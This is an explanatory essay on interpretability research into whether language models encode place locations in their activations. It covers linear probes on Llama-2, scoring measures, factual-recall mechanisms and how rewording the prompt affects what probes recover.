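# Do geographic representations in language models survive changes in prompt wording, or do coordinate prompts elicit memorised answers?

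## Reading a place's location from a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. When it processes the name of a town, its activations (the numbers it computes internally) contain enough information for a simple regression to estimate the town's latitude and longitude. The best-known demonstration is *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), which used mainly Meta's Llama-2 models. Its regressions explained about nine tenths of the variance in the coordinates of places left out of the fitting. According to *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero, 2025), Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard had tried something similar in 2021 with 3,527 cities and 249 countries and territories. Their largest model had 345 million parameters,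 compared with 70 billion for the largest Llama-2.

People still disagree about what the result means, specifically where the information comes from and whether it is always present in the activations or only when the prompt requires it.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and place names usually break into several. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran thousands of names of places and historical figures through the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open research models. The tokenizer split 97% of the names into more than one token, and the median was three.

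The model looks up a starting vector for each token, and a stack of layers then revises it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) breaks each layer into two steps. An attention block gathers information from the current token and earlier ones, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add their result to the vector instead of replacing it. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a communication channel in which whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless some layer deletes it.

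An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. It has 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest. A neuron is a single value inside the feed-forward block, just after the block applies a non-linear function. One feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a question in the prompt can change the activations at a place name only if it comes before the name.

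### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe is a linear regression that researchers train to predict some property, here latitude and longitude, from activations. The language model itself stays frozen throughout. Gurnee and Tegmark took 39,585 names of cities, lakes, buildings and other places around the world, ran each one through the model, and saved the activation at the last token of the name at every layer. For a given layer this yields a matrix $A$ with one row per place and one column per number in the activation. A second matrix, $Y$, holds the true coordinates. The probe is the set of weights $W$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

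$$\sum_i \|y_i - a_i W\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{j,k} W_{jk}^2$$

Here $a_i$ and $y_i$ are the rows of $A$ and $Y$ for place $i$. The first term is ordinary squared error. The second term, which makes this ridge regression, charges a price for large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the price. The best weights are

$$\hat{W} = (A^{T}A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^{T}Y$$

and the probe's predictions are $\hat{Y} = A\hat{W}$. Gurnee and Tegmark choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation within the training places.

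A toy case shows the machinery. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and three training cities gave these (invented) values:

| City | Number 1 | Number 2 | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 0 | 2 | 60 | 11 |
| Cairo | 1 | −1 | 30 | 31 |
| Lisbon | −1 | −1 | 39 | −9 |

The average latitude is 43 and the average longitude is 11. Subtract these from the targets (the activations already average zero) and $A^{T}A$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 6, so the inverse is easy. With $\lambda = 0$ the formula gives

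latitude = 43 − 4.5 × (number 1) + 8.5 × (number 2)

longitude = 11 + 20 × (number 1)

which reproduces all three cities exactly. Now take Rome, which had no part in the fitting. If its activation is (0.1, 0.2), the probe predicts 44.25° N, 13° E. That is a spot in the Adriatic, some 260 km from Rome.

Only the Rome prediction is informative, because the probe would have matched any targets for the three cities it was fitted to, having three free numbers per coordinate (two weights and an average). Real probes have thousands of weights per coordinate, so memorising the training set is a serious concern. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews a check that Hewitt and Liang devised, which retrains the probe on random labels and subtracts its score on those from its score on the real ones. The difference tends to be large for linear probes but is often small for more flexible, non-linear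 ones.

### Scoring the predictions

The usual score is R², the share of variance in the true values that the predictions explain on items outside the training set:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

A perfect probe gets 1. A probe that always guesses the average $\bar{y}$ gets 0, and a worse one goes negative.

Spearman correlation measures only rank order. If we set $\lambda = 2$ in the toy case, the longitude weight drops from 20 to 10, so Cairo moves from 31° E to 21° E, Lisbon moves from 9° W to 1° E, and Oslo does not move. The cities are still in the right order from west to east, so the Spearman correlation is 1, but two of the three are ten degrees off and R² on these cities is 0.75. The gap between the two measures can be much wider. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026)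 trained probes on small models that process nested brackets, then tested them on longer and deeper strings than those in training. The predictions still correlated positively with the true values and roughly kept their order, but the absolute values were so far off that R² fell below zero.

Neither score accounts for how crowded a region is. A prediction that misses a Siberian town by 500 km may still be closer to that town than the prediction for almost any other place in the dataset. A 500 km error down the US East Coast from New York would pass Philadelphia, Baltimore and Washington. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also report proximity error. For each place, they calculate the share of places whose predictions fall closer to its true location than its own prediction does. Zero is perfect, and random predictions give 0.5. In the toy case, no other city's prediction is closer to Rome than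 Rome's own, so Rome's proximity error is zero even though its prediction is off by 260 km.

*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) discusses a separate problem, which is that longitude is circular. Fiji and Samoa are about 10 degrees of longitude apart, but Fiji is near 178° E and Samoa is near 172° W, so a regression on the raw values treats them as about 350 degrees apart. A probe can therefore have a lower R² in the Pacific for reasons unrelated to the language model.

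### Three explanations of a successful probe

If the probe scores well on held-out places, one explanation is that the model holds a map-like representation of location. Its activations would have higher values along one direction for places further north and along another for places further east, and the same directions would work for Norwegian towns and Egyptian lakes. Gurnee and Tegmark favour a version of this explanation. They conjecture that the model has a mesh of reference points at several scales and encodes each place as a mixture of the nearest ones.

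Another explanation is coordinate recall, in which the model retrieves a place's coordinates as figures memorised from training text. Wikipedia articles about towns often print their coordinates, and a model may store these the way it stores the name of a capital. The probe would then be reading a number the model had retrieved for its output. Language models handle numbers as text tokens, as De Sabbata and colleagues point out, so "41" is first a symbol and needn't behave like a quantity. A linear probe might still recover the coordinates if each symbol had its own direction in the activations, because it could learn a separate weight for each and add up the results.

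The model may instead encode only which country a place is in and which words are associated with its name. De Sabbata and colleagues note that the Wikipedia pages for Loughborough and Market Harborough both mention "market town" in the first paragraph and "Leicester" in the second, so a model that has learned to predict such text will probably produce similar activations for the two names, without using coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark describe how a probe could produce a map from activations that contain one on-off number for each country. The probe would set the latitude weight to about 65 for Norway, 27 for Egypt and 40 for Portugal, for example, and so put every place at the centre of its country. It would learn where the countries are from the coordinates in its own training data, so the model would need to supply only the country. Such a probe would score very well. Barenholtz finds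 that predicting each country's average position gives an R² of about 0.96 on the same world dataset.

These explanations are not exclusive. A model could have memorised the digits for Paris and have only a vague regional sense of a village in the Auvergne. More interestingly, word associations can themselves produce something map-like. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the assumption that how often two place names occur together depends, apart from how common each name is, only on the distance between the places:

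$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j \, C(\mathrm{dist}(x_i, x_j))$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other, $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate frequencies, $x_i$ and $x_j$ are their positions, and $C$ is some function of distance. The paper then proves that when simple models learn one fixed vector per word from these co-occurrences, the components of the vectors vary as sine waves across the positions. The slow waves change gradually across a region and give a linear probe the rough location, and faster waves make it more precise. The proofs assume that positions are evenly spaced, which is not true of cities, and for large language models the paper offers matching measurements, not a proof. Still, it shows how a model could learn part of a map from word statistics if nearby places often appear in the same sentences.

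### Decodable is not the same as used

All three explanations concern what information the activations contain. A probe cannot show whether the model uses that information. Belinkov explains that researchers train the probe separately from the model, and that nothing in the procedure checks whether the model's predictions depend on what the probe finds. Gurnee and Tegmark give the same caveat about their method.

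Information that a probe can recover sometimes has little effect on a model's output. In the bracket models of Sharma and colleagues, a probe could read off how many brackets were open at each point, but deleting the directions that carried this depth signal barely affected performance. Blocking a single attention link, from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket, cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967, against 0.014 for a randomly chosen link. These are tiny two-layer models, and other interventions in the same paper suggest that the depth directions play some part in steering attention, so it would be too strong to call them unused. But *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in OLMo-2-1B, a pre-trained model with about a billion parameters. A probe achieved a high R² for an ideal predictor's estimate of the hidden state behind a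 sequence, yet swapping in a whole activation from another input failed to steer the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in image models that count objects, where swapping middle-layer activations flipped the model's answer although probes could recover little about the count from them.

To test whether a model uses location information, researchers have to intervene by changing the part of the activation that carries it, or setting that part to zero (an ablation), and see whether the model's output changes.

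### Why the wording of the prompt matters

Gurnee and Tegmark ask whether context can "induce or suppress the recall of these facts". One way to test this is to compare a bare-name prompt, which contains only the place's name, with a coordinate question, which asks for its latitude and longitude. If the location signal comes only from recalling coordinates on request, a probe should do well on activations from the coordinate question and badly on those from the bare name. If the model computes a map-like location whenever it processes a place name, the wording should matter much less, and a probe trained on one prompt should have a fair chance of working on the other.

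The country-and-associations explanation also predicts a signal that is stable across prompts, because "Loughborough" is associated with "Leicester" whether or not the prompt asks for coordinates. Stability is therefore evidence against recall on request, but it does very little to show whether the model has a map or a set of associations.

A prompt's wording can also influence what a probe finds. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) probes activations under a prompt that asks for latitude and longitude, and finds location most precise in the later layers. The paper takes this as evidence that the model progressively organises geographic information through its layers. That may be right, but if a model is about to print coordinates, its activations would plausibly encode them most precisely near the output whether it computed or retrieved them.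 De Sabbata and colleagues add the province, state or UK country after each place name to distinguish places that share a name (Italy alone has 77 called San Lorenzo). They also average the activations over the whole prompt, including the region's name, and therefore expect some similarity between places in the same region.

A model could be retrieving memorised coordinates by default, even when the prompt contains only a place's name. Gurnee and Tegmark observe that training rewards a model for forming, at each name, a representation that suits any question that might follow.

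## What a question about coordinates makes a model do

A question about coordinates can change the activations at "Lyon" only if it comes before the name, because attention, the only route between tokens, looks backwards. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write this restriction as a mask, usually known as the causal mask. For the token at position $r$, an attention head computes a relevance score $s_{rc}$ for each position $c$, adds the mask $M_{rc}$, and turns the results into weights:

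$$a_{rc} = \frac{e^{\,s_{rc}+M_{rc}}}{\sum_k e^{\,s_{rk}+M_{rk}}}, \qquad M_{rc} = \begin{cases} 0 & c \le r \\ -\infty & c > r \end{cases}$$

Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, every later token gets zero weight. For example, a head at "Lyon" might score "Lyon" itself at 2 and the word "coordinates" at 1. Counting only these two words, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 if "coordinates" comes earlier in the prompt, so about a quarter of what the head collects comes from the question. If "coordinates" comes later, the weights are 1 and 0.

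The same holds for the whole stack of layers. The starting vector at "Lyon" depends only on that token. The first layer mixes in vectors from earlier positions, and each later layer mixes the previous layer's outputs under the same mask, so later tokens never affect the activations at "Lyon". "Lyon. What are its coordinates?" and "Lyon. Who is its mayor?" therefore produce the same activations there, apart from rounding differences.

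So if an experimenter put ten different questions after the name and read the activations at the name, the probe would be perfectly stable, but this would show only that the code works. A useful test puts the question before the name, as Gurnee and Tegmark do in their prompts.

Putting words in front of a name adds a question, but it can also change the name's token and move it out of the first position. Many tokenizers use one token for a word that opens a text and another for the same word after a space. Geva and colleagues also found that stopping a model from attending to the first token usually did a lot of damage to its prediction, whatever that token was. A prompt that starts directly with "Lyon" could give unusual activations for that reason alone. Gurnee and Tegmark put a beginning-of-sequence token before the name, so presumably that token is affected by being first and the name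 is not.

### Where to take the reading

The readout position is the token at which the experimenter takes the activations. Together with the order of the words, it decides what a probe could possibly pick up:

| Prompt | Readout position | What can affect the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon | last token of the name | the name |
| Lyon. What are its coordinates? | last token of the name | the name (same activation as above) |
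| Lyon. What are its coordinates? | question mark | the name and the question |
| What are the coordinates of Lyon? | last token of the name | the question and the name |
| The coordinates of Lyon are | "are" | the question and the name, with the answer due next |
| The coordinates of Lyon are 45.76 N, | comma | all of that, plus the latitude itself |

Decoding latitude in the last case would be pointless, because the prompt contains it.

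The prompts "What are the coordinates of Lyon" and "The coordinates of Lyon are" ask for the same thing but differ in what the model has to predict next. After the first, the most likely next token is a question mark, so the model doesn't have to produce digits yet. After the second, the next token probably starts the number. If a probe did better at "are" than at "Lyon", the experimenter couldn't attribute the improvement to wording, because the readout position changed too. A clean test of wording keeps the readout at the last token of the name and changes only the text before it.

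### How a model retrieves a fact

Geva and colleagues also give the best-known account of what a model does between reading a factual prompt and completing it. They used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which gives a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (owned by) and leaves the model to supply the attribute (Apple). They tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers), keeping about 1,200 prompts for each model, all of which it completed correctly.

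Their main method extends the causal mask by also setting the attention score between the last token and a chosen earlier token to $-\infty$ over several neighbouring layers. They then measured how far the probability of the right answer dropped. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, mostly in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, mostly at earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last token before information about the subject.

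By then the model has added a lot of information to its representation of the subject. Geva and colleagues converted the activation at the subject's last token into the 50 vocabulary items that scored highest, and measured what share of them appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half, a build-up they call enrichment. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2's list included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", along with "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Zeroing the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward blocks cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention blocks cut it by less than 30%.

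The model still has to select one of the subject's many attributes at the last token. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, the eventual answer ranked first in the vocabulary in at least one attention block's contribution to the last token. In those cases, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own activation, out of roughly 50,000 tokens, so the attention block was selecting an attribute rather than just copying the top-ranked token. Some attention heads seem to specialise in linking subjects to attributes of a certain kind. One GPT-2 head connects Helsinki with "Finnish" and Minneapolis with "Minnesota".

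How far this carries over to newer models is uncertain. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward blocks are important in GPT-type models, but finds that in Qwen-type models factual associations are located more in the attention blocks. Even in GPT-2, for about a third of the prompts, the researchers found no attention block that singled out the answer.

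### What this would mean for Lyon

None of these experiments measured how a model retrieves coordinates, so this example about Lyon is inferred from them. Suppose a model has memorised the city's printed coordinates, 45.76 N, 4.84 E. Given "The coordinates of Lyon are", it would build up associations at the word "Lyon" (France, the Rhône, silk), pass the request for coordinates to the word "are", and then use attention to retrieve the coordinates from "Lyon".

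The model outputs one token at a time. Geva and colleagues counted a prediction as the attribute even if it was only a fragment, such as "Wash" for "Washington". With coordinates, the fragment is a digit or two. Llama-2's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so its first token for Lyon's latitude would be "4". The final layers at "are" must rank "4" above the alternatives to output it, whether the model retrieved or computed it.

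That one digit could take a probe surprisingly far. Suppose the activations at "are" encoded nothing but the tens digit of the latitude and the hemisphere. The probe could then place each town in the middle of its ten-degree band. If towns are spread evenly within a band, the leftover variance is $10^2/12 \approx 8.3$. In a world dataset whose latitudes have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, the total variance is 625, and so

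$$R^2 \approx 1 - \frac{8.3}{625} \approx 0.99$$

Within France, the tens digit of latitude explains much less of the variation. For towns spread evenly between 42.5° and 51° N, it only separates those below 50° from those above, which gives an R² of about 0.3. A very high worldwide score just before the answer could therefore come from a model that has retrieved only that digit. Scores for longitude should drop more, because the model writes longitude later and may not have retrieved it yet.

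Enrichment would also explain how a bare name could carry memorised digits. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject comes first, so the causal mask forces the model to enrich it without any information about the relation. If "45" is among the many associations a model adds at "Lyon", a probe might read it there even when the prompt contains no question. These associations can include numbers. GPT-2's list for Iron Man begins with "3" and "2", presumably because of the film sequels. But the Wikipedia count doesn't show whether they also include latitudes, because Geva and colleagues removed tokens shorter than three characters, such as "45", from the word sets they compared against.

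When the question comes before the place name, the attention mask allows it to influence the enrichment of that name. Geva and colleagues split their prompts by word order and found that information from the subject reached the last token in the same range of layers for both orders. This result is about when the information moves, so it leaves open whether the words "coordinates of" cause the model to add different information at "Lyon". A probe trained and tested on reworded prompts can help to settle that question.

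### Whether models have coordinates to recall

Coordinate recall needs memorised coordinates, and models appear to have them for some places and lack them for many others.

In *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023) asked several models for the coordinates of 3,527 cities with more than 100,000 people. With "The geo-coordinates of [city] are", the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, Llama-2's predecessor, gave coordinates for 84% of the cities, with a mean error of 1,082 km. With "The latitude and longitude of [city] are", it gave coordinates for only 10%, but the mean error was 521 km. When it gave no coordinates, it might write something like "Lobito is located in Angola". With three worked examples before the prompt, it gave coordinates for 99% of cities under both wordings, and the mean errors rose to 1,634 and 1,469 km respectively.

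Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the model tends to give no coordinates for cities whose coordinates it never saw in training, and that the worked examples more or less force it to guess. This explanation fits the numbers and would mean that some of the better answers are memorised. The averages of 521 km and 1,082 km are also hard to compare because they cover different sets of cities.

Truong, Lau and Qi (2026), in *GPSBench*, reach a different conclusion after testing 14 newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the models to name the place at a pair of coordinates, then shifted the coordinates by random noise with a standard deviation of up to 1 km. Accuracy stayed between 6% and 9% for the city and between 79% and 82% for the country. They reason that noise would have broken memorised pairs of coordinates and places, so the models must rely on something more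 general.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. A kilometre is about 0.009 degrees of latitude, so the noise might turn 45.764 into 45.773. That would make little difference to a model that had memorised Lyon's latitude as "45.8" or "45.76". City-level accuracy was also low to begin with, so it had little room to fall. And the task goes from numbers to names, while a coordinate question goes from names to numbers.

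In their other, more direct test, the models were given a city's name and latitude and had to supply the longitude to within 0.1 degrees, which is 11 km at most. They succeeded 8.3% of the time on average, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 12.4%. This is good evidence against wholesale memorisation of GeoNames, the place-name database the cities came from. But GeoNames includes many obscure towns (one example is a San Diego at 10.3° N, which can't be the one in California), so the average could hide excellent recall for well-known cities such as Lyon.

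The evidence from landmarks is mixed. In *The World As Large Language Models See It*, Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 times each for the coordinates of St. Anne's Column in Innsbruck, to six decimal places. GPT-4o's answers were typically 268 m from the column and scattered, with a standard deviation of 153 m from north to south. Gemini's were typically 317 m away but clustered around a point due north of the column, with a standard deviation of under 20 m in each direction. Neither model reliably repeated the true coordinates. Abbasi and colleagues suspect that better-known buildings north of the column pulled the estimates towards them. Gemini's cluster could equally come from memorised coordinates for something nearby, such as the city as a whole.

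Models can learn coordinates as strings when trained to. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* finds that exact coordinates, written as text, work as unique labels for places during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset).

### When the answer and the activations disagree

If models answered coordinate questions using the same information that a probe finds, accurate answers should accompany high probe scores. Decoupes and Guille (2026), in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, measured both for the 1,000 most populous municipalities of metropolitan France. They tested models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They used three prompts, in English and French: the municipality's name alone, a question such as "Where is the city of La Rochelle?", and a request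 for its geographical coordinates.

Decoupes and Guille extracted coordinates from each model's written reply to the coordinate question and computed the distance to the true location. The best model, the base version of Mistral-Small-24B, was off by 87 km on average. Below 7 billion parameters, only models with instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests) gave usable coordinates. The base versions got the format wrong too often to be scored.

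They fitted a ridge regression to the last-layer activations at the last token of each city's name, using 100 of the cities for training and the other 900 for testing. This also works on small base models, since the model doesn't have to give an answer. Among the Qwen base models, the regression's accuracy tended to improve steadily as size increased from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

Instruction tuning made small models' answers usable, but in the Llama family it made coordinates harder to decode linearly from the models' activations. Decoupes and Guille suggest that tuning may keep the information but disturb its linear form, or may dilute the information to make room for conversational skills. Either way, ranking models by their answers would give a different order from ranking them by how well coordinates can be decoded.

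Some of the errors in the written answers have little to do with location. Several Mistral and Llama models omitted the minus sign from western longitudes, which reflected Brittany across the Greenwich meridian. Brest lies at about 4.5° W, so losing the sign moves it some 660 km east, into Champagne. Stray characters in smaller models' output also caused the extraction script to cut off everything after the whole degrees. In both cases, a model with a good internal estimate would score badly.

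The regression also depended on the prompt. Both questions gave better results than the bare name, and the request for coordinates, especially in French, usually gave the best, with exceptions such as Llama 3.1 8B. The questions come before the name, so the causal mask allows them to affect the name's representation. "Where is the city of La Rochelle?" helped even though it doesn't ask for numbers, so the improvement may not come from recall on request. Both questions contain the words "the city of", which would help a model interpret an ambiguous name like Nice or Tours. Decoupes and Guille also read only the last layer, where a model prepares its next token, and location could be just as easy to decode from a bare name a few layers earlier. The experiments on Llama-2 and on image-and-text models address how much the prompt matters at other layers and in other models.

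Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, show that the format of a question strongly affects the answers. They asked about direction, distance and borders between 506 wards (small electoral districts) in English cities, using both three-option and yes/no questions. They also paired each question with its opposite, such as "Is X east of Y?" and "Is X west of Y?", and counted a model as consistent only if it got both right. The table gives some of their results, in per cent, for models answering without step-by-step reasoning. The last row shows the scores expected from random guessing.

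| Model | Three options: accuracy | Three options: consistency | Yes/no: accuracy | Yes/no: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.7 | 48.7 | 55.0 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.5 | 24.3 | 48.0 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.3 | 28.5 | 49.1 | 0.3 |
| Guessing | 33.3 | 11.1 | 50.0 | 25.0 |

Llama-3.1-8B looks fairly competent on three-option questions but barely better than chance on yes/no questions. Qwen3-1.7B answers both questions correctly in almost none of the yes/no pairs, as would happen if it gave the same answer to a question and its opposite. Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama's yes/no accuracy to 61.6% but lowered its three-option accuracy to 50.6%.

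Part of the gap comes from how "close" is defined. Radouane and colleagues labelled two wards as close if they were less than about 48 km apart, but didn't give the models that threshold. They estimated each model's own threshold from its answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 17 km in yes/no questions and 43 km in questions with three options, perhaps because the named alternatives provided a comparison. So a model could place two wards correctly and still get the question wrong because its threshold was lower than the researchers'.

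Truong and colleagues found a similar gap on direction questions. Models tended to wrongly put Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, apparently because Canada is north of the United States. They answered correctly when the prompt included both cities' coordinates. The set had only 22 questions, but the result suggests that models don't automatically retrieve coordinates whenever they would help answer a question.

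Radouane and colleagues also trained probes to identify which kind of question a model was processing (direction, distance, borders or a combination). For the Llama and Qwen models, the probes were more than 99.9% accurate on a random test split. This accuracy is not evidence that the models had located the wards. The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens of the question, including words such as "close" and "north", so a probe could succeed by detecting the wording of the prompt. Oddly, accuracy was only 53–58% for the Mistral models, even though their prompts contained the same words.

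## Llama-2 under reworded prompts

Gurnee and Tegmark released their prompt experiment in 2023 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. They used the same question for every place, so a probe couldn't score well just by detecting the question's wording. They also took activations only at the last token of the place's name, which came after any extra words.

### The places and the scores

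The world set has 39,585 places from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark dropped places whose English Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020, because a model would be less likely to know them. The US set has 29,997 places in the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C., including counties, colleges and ZIP codes. The New York set has 19,838 places from a list that the city government publishes, including schools, bridges and public housing.

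Some of these names give away part of the location. About a quarter of the world places came with a state or province attached, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed this to "Iowa's Dallas County" to avoid taking activations at the word "Iowa", but attention can still carry information from "Iowa" to "County". The United Kingdom has many more railway stations in the set than any other country, so a probe could learn that a name ending in "station" is probably British. The US set includes ZIP codes, whose first digit runs from 0 in the Northeast to 9 on the Pacific coast. Because these clues are in the names, rewording the prompt doesn't remove them.

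The models were the base versions of Llama-2, without instruction tuning. Probe scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. These are the R² values for linear probes 60% of the way through the layers:

| Model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |

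A more flexible, non-linear probe improved little on the linear one. For the 70B model, it scored 0.926 on the world set but only 0.312 on New York, where the linear probe scored higher.

The low New York scores don't mean large errors in kilometres, because R² compares errors with the spread of the places. Suppose again that latitudes in the world set have a standard deviation of 25 degrees. An R² of 0.911 then leaves a typical latitude error of

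$$25 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.911} \approx 7.5 \text{ degrees}$$

or about 830 km. New York City is only about 0.4 degrees from north to south. If its places have a standard deviation of 0.08 degrees, an R² of 0.359 leaves a typical error of 0.064 degrees, or 7 km. But guessing the middle of the city every time would give a typical error of 9 km, so the probe has added very little.

### Five versions of the prompt

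The table shows the conditions that Gurnee and Tegmark used for places, with Lyon as the example where possible.

| Condition | What the model receives | Effect on the probe's R² |
|---|---|---|
| Bare name | Lyon | (the reference) |
| Coordinate question | What is the latitude and longitude of Lyon | little or none |
| Regional hint | a question about where in the US, or in New York City, the place is | little or none |
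| Random tokens | ten random tokens, then Lyon | marked drop |
| Capitals | LYON | smaller drop |

The regional hints apply only to the US and New York sets, where they should help with names such as City Hall that many cities share. Gurnee and Tegmark drew ten new random tokens for each place, and tried capital letters on only some of the datasets. They plot the R² scores for all three model sizes and describe the differences in words, but don't give figures for each prompt.

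The paper's abstract calls the representations "robust to prompting variations", while the introduction and discussion call them "fairly robust". The second description is more accurate, because adding random tokens to the prompt reduced probe performance.

In a related test, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes to predict the publication dates of newspaper headlines. The score improved notably when they took the activations at a full stop after the headline instead of at its last word. None of the changes in wording had improved it notably. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that the model stores a summary of the sentence at the full stop. They don't report a similar test for place names.

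### What the bare-name result rules out

The bare-name probe did about as well as the probe for the coordinate question. It should have done badly if the location signal appeared only when the prompt asked for coordinates, so this is good evidence that the question doesn't create the signal, at least at the last token of the name.

This result is weaker evidence that the question adds nothing. On the world set, the 70B model already scored 0.911 without a question, so there was little room for improvement. New York left much more room, but neither the coordinate question nor the regional hint raised the score much. The hint's failure also suggests that ambiguous names were not the main problem. The model apparently lacks the information to locate most of these places within the city, perhaps because few texts print the coordinates of a particular housing block.

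Gurnee and Tegmark don't report how Llama-2 answered the coordinate question, so it isn't clear that the question led the model to retrieve any coordinates. If it did, the retrieval may have come after the readout, too late for the prompt experiment to detect. As in the factual prompts that Geva and colleagues studied, the model might retrieve memorised digits only when it starts to answer, while the activations at "Lyon" stay much the same.

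Nor does it exclude recall that the name alone triggers, in which case a question would have nothing to add.

It might seem that a model with memorised coordinates would score higher than 0.911. The tens digit and hemisphere of every latitude would be enough for an R² of about 0.99. But Gurnee and Tegmark point out that their data contains many names the models don't know. Suppose a model retrieves the tens digit for a share $p$ of the places and nothing for the rest, so that the probe guesses the average latitude for those. Then

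$$R^2 \approx 1 - \frac{p \times 8.3 + (1-p) \times 625}{625} \approx 0.987\,p$$

and an R² of 0.911 corresponds to $p \approx 0.92$. So one crude digit for nine places in ten would do as well as a fairly blurry map covering all of them. The overall score can't separate these two cases. The size of the errors for each place could, because the digit account predicts small errors for most places and very large ones for a minority.

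### Why they expected a stable signal

Gurnee and Tegmark expected the signal to be robust because training rewards a model for encoding information that helps predict whatever text comes later. After "Lyon", a training text might mention the city's river, its football club or the drive to Geneva, and the model can use its activations at "Lyon" to predict all of these.

This is a good reason to expect a location signal with a bare name, but it applies less to a prompt that begins with a question, which gives the model a clue about what it will need. In principle, the model could prepare the coordinates of Lyon after one question and the name of its mayor after another. The coordinate question made little difference, which suggests that Llama-2 doesn't specialise much in this way, or at least that any specialisation doesn't affect how well a probe can read location. However, none of Gurnee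 and Tegmark's questions about places made location irrelevant. A question about something unrelated, such as the mayor, would have been a better test because it could have shown whether the location signal got weaker.

The argument applies equally to memorised digits. A model whose activations at "Lyon" already encoded "45" would be better at predicting an article that prints the coordinates next. If the training incentive produces stable activations, they could encode either a map or memorised digits.

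### Random tokens and capitals

Gurnee and Tegmark were surprised by how much the random tokens lowered the score, and they don't offer an explanation. The drop does show that the experiment could detect an effect of the preceding text. If nothing had changed the score, the probes might have been insensitive to context.

One possible cause is that extra tokens take attention away from the name. In the earlier example, an attention head gave "Lyon" a score of 2. Adding ten tokens that each score 0 lowers the weight on "Lyon" from 1 to $e^2/(e^2+10)$, or about 0.42. But "What is the latitude and longitude of" is also seven words long, probably close to ten tokens, and didn't do similar damage. So the main cause is probably neither the number of extra tokens nor the name's later position.

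A more important difference may be that every place had the same question but its own random tokens. If a question shifts all the activations by the same amount, a newly fitted probe can cancel the shift by changing its constant term. Random tokens shift each place's activation differently, so no single constant can cancel the shifts. For example, Llama-2's vocabulary includes fragments of Russian, French and German, and a few Russian or German fragments before "Lyon" might push its activation towards the wrong country.

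To see how much this could cost, suppose a probe reads longitude from one direction in the activations, where the true signal has variance $s^2$ and the random tokens add independent noise with variance $n^2$. The best possible linear prediction from that direction has

$$R^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2+n^2}$$

If the noise has half the standard deviation of the signal, R² drops from 1 to 0.8. A real probe can use thousands of directions and could avoid some of the noise, so R² might drop less. In this case, the model could still be representing Lyon's location perfectly well, with something else added.

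Alternatively, the random tokens may stop the model from recognising the place at all. The last random token could look like the start of a longer word or name, or the model could treat the whole input as gibberish and do less to identify anything in it. The training argument doesn't rule this out, because it only covers text like the training data, where place names rarely follow ten unrelated word fragments.

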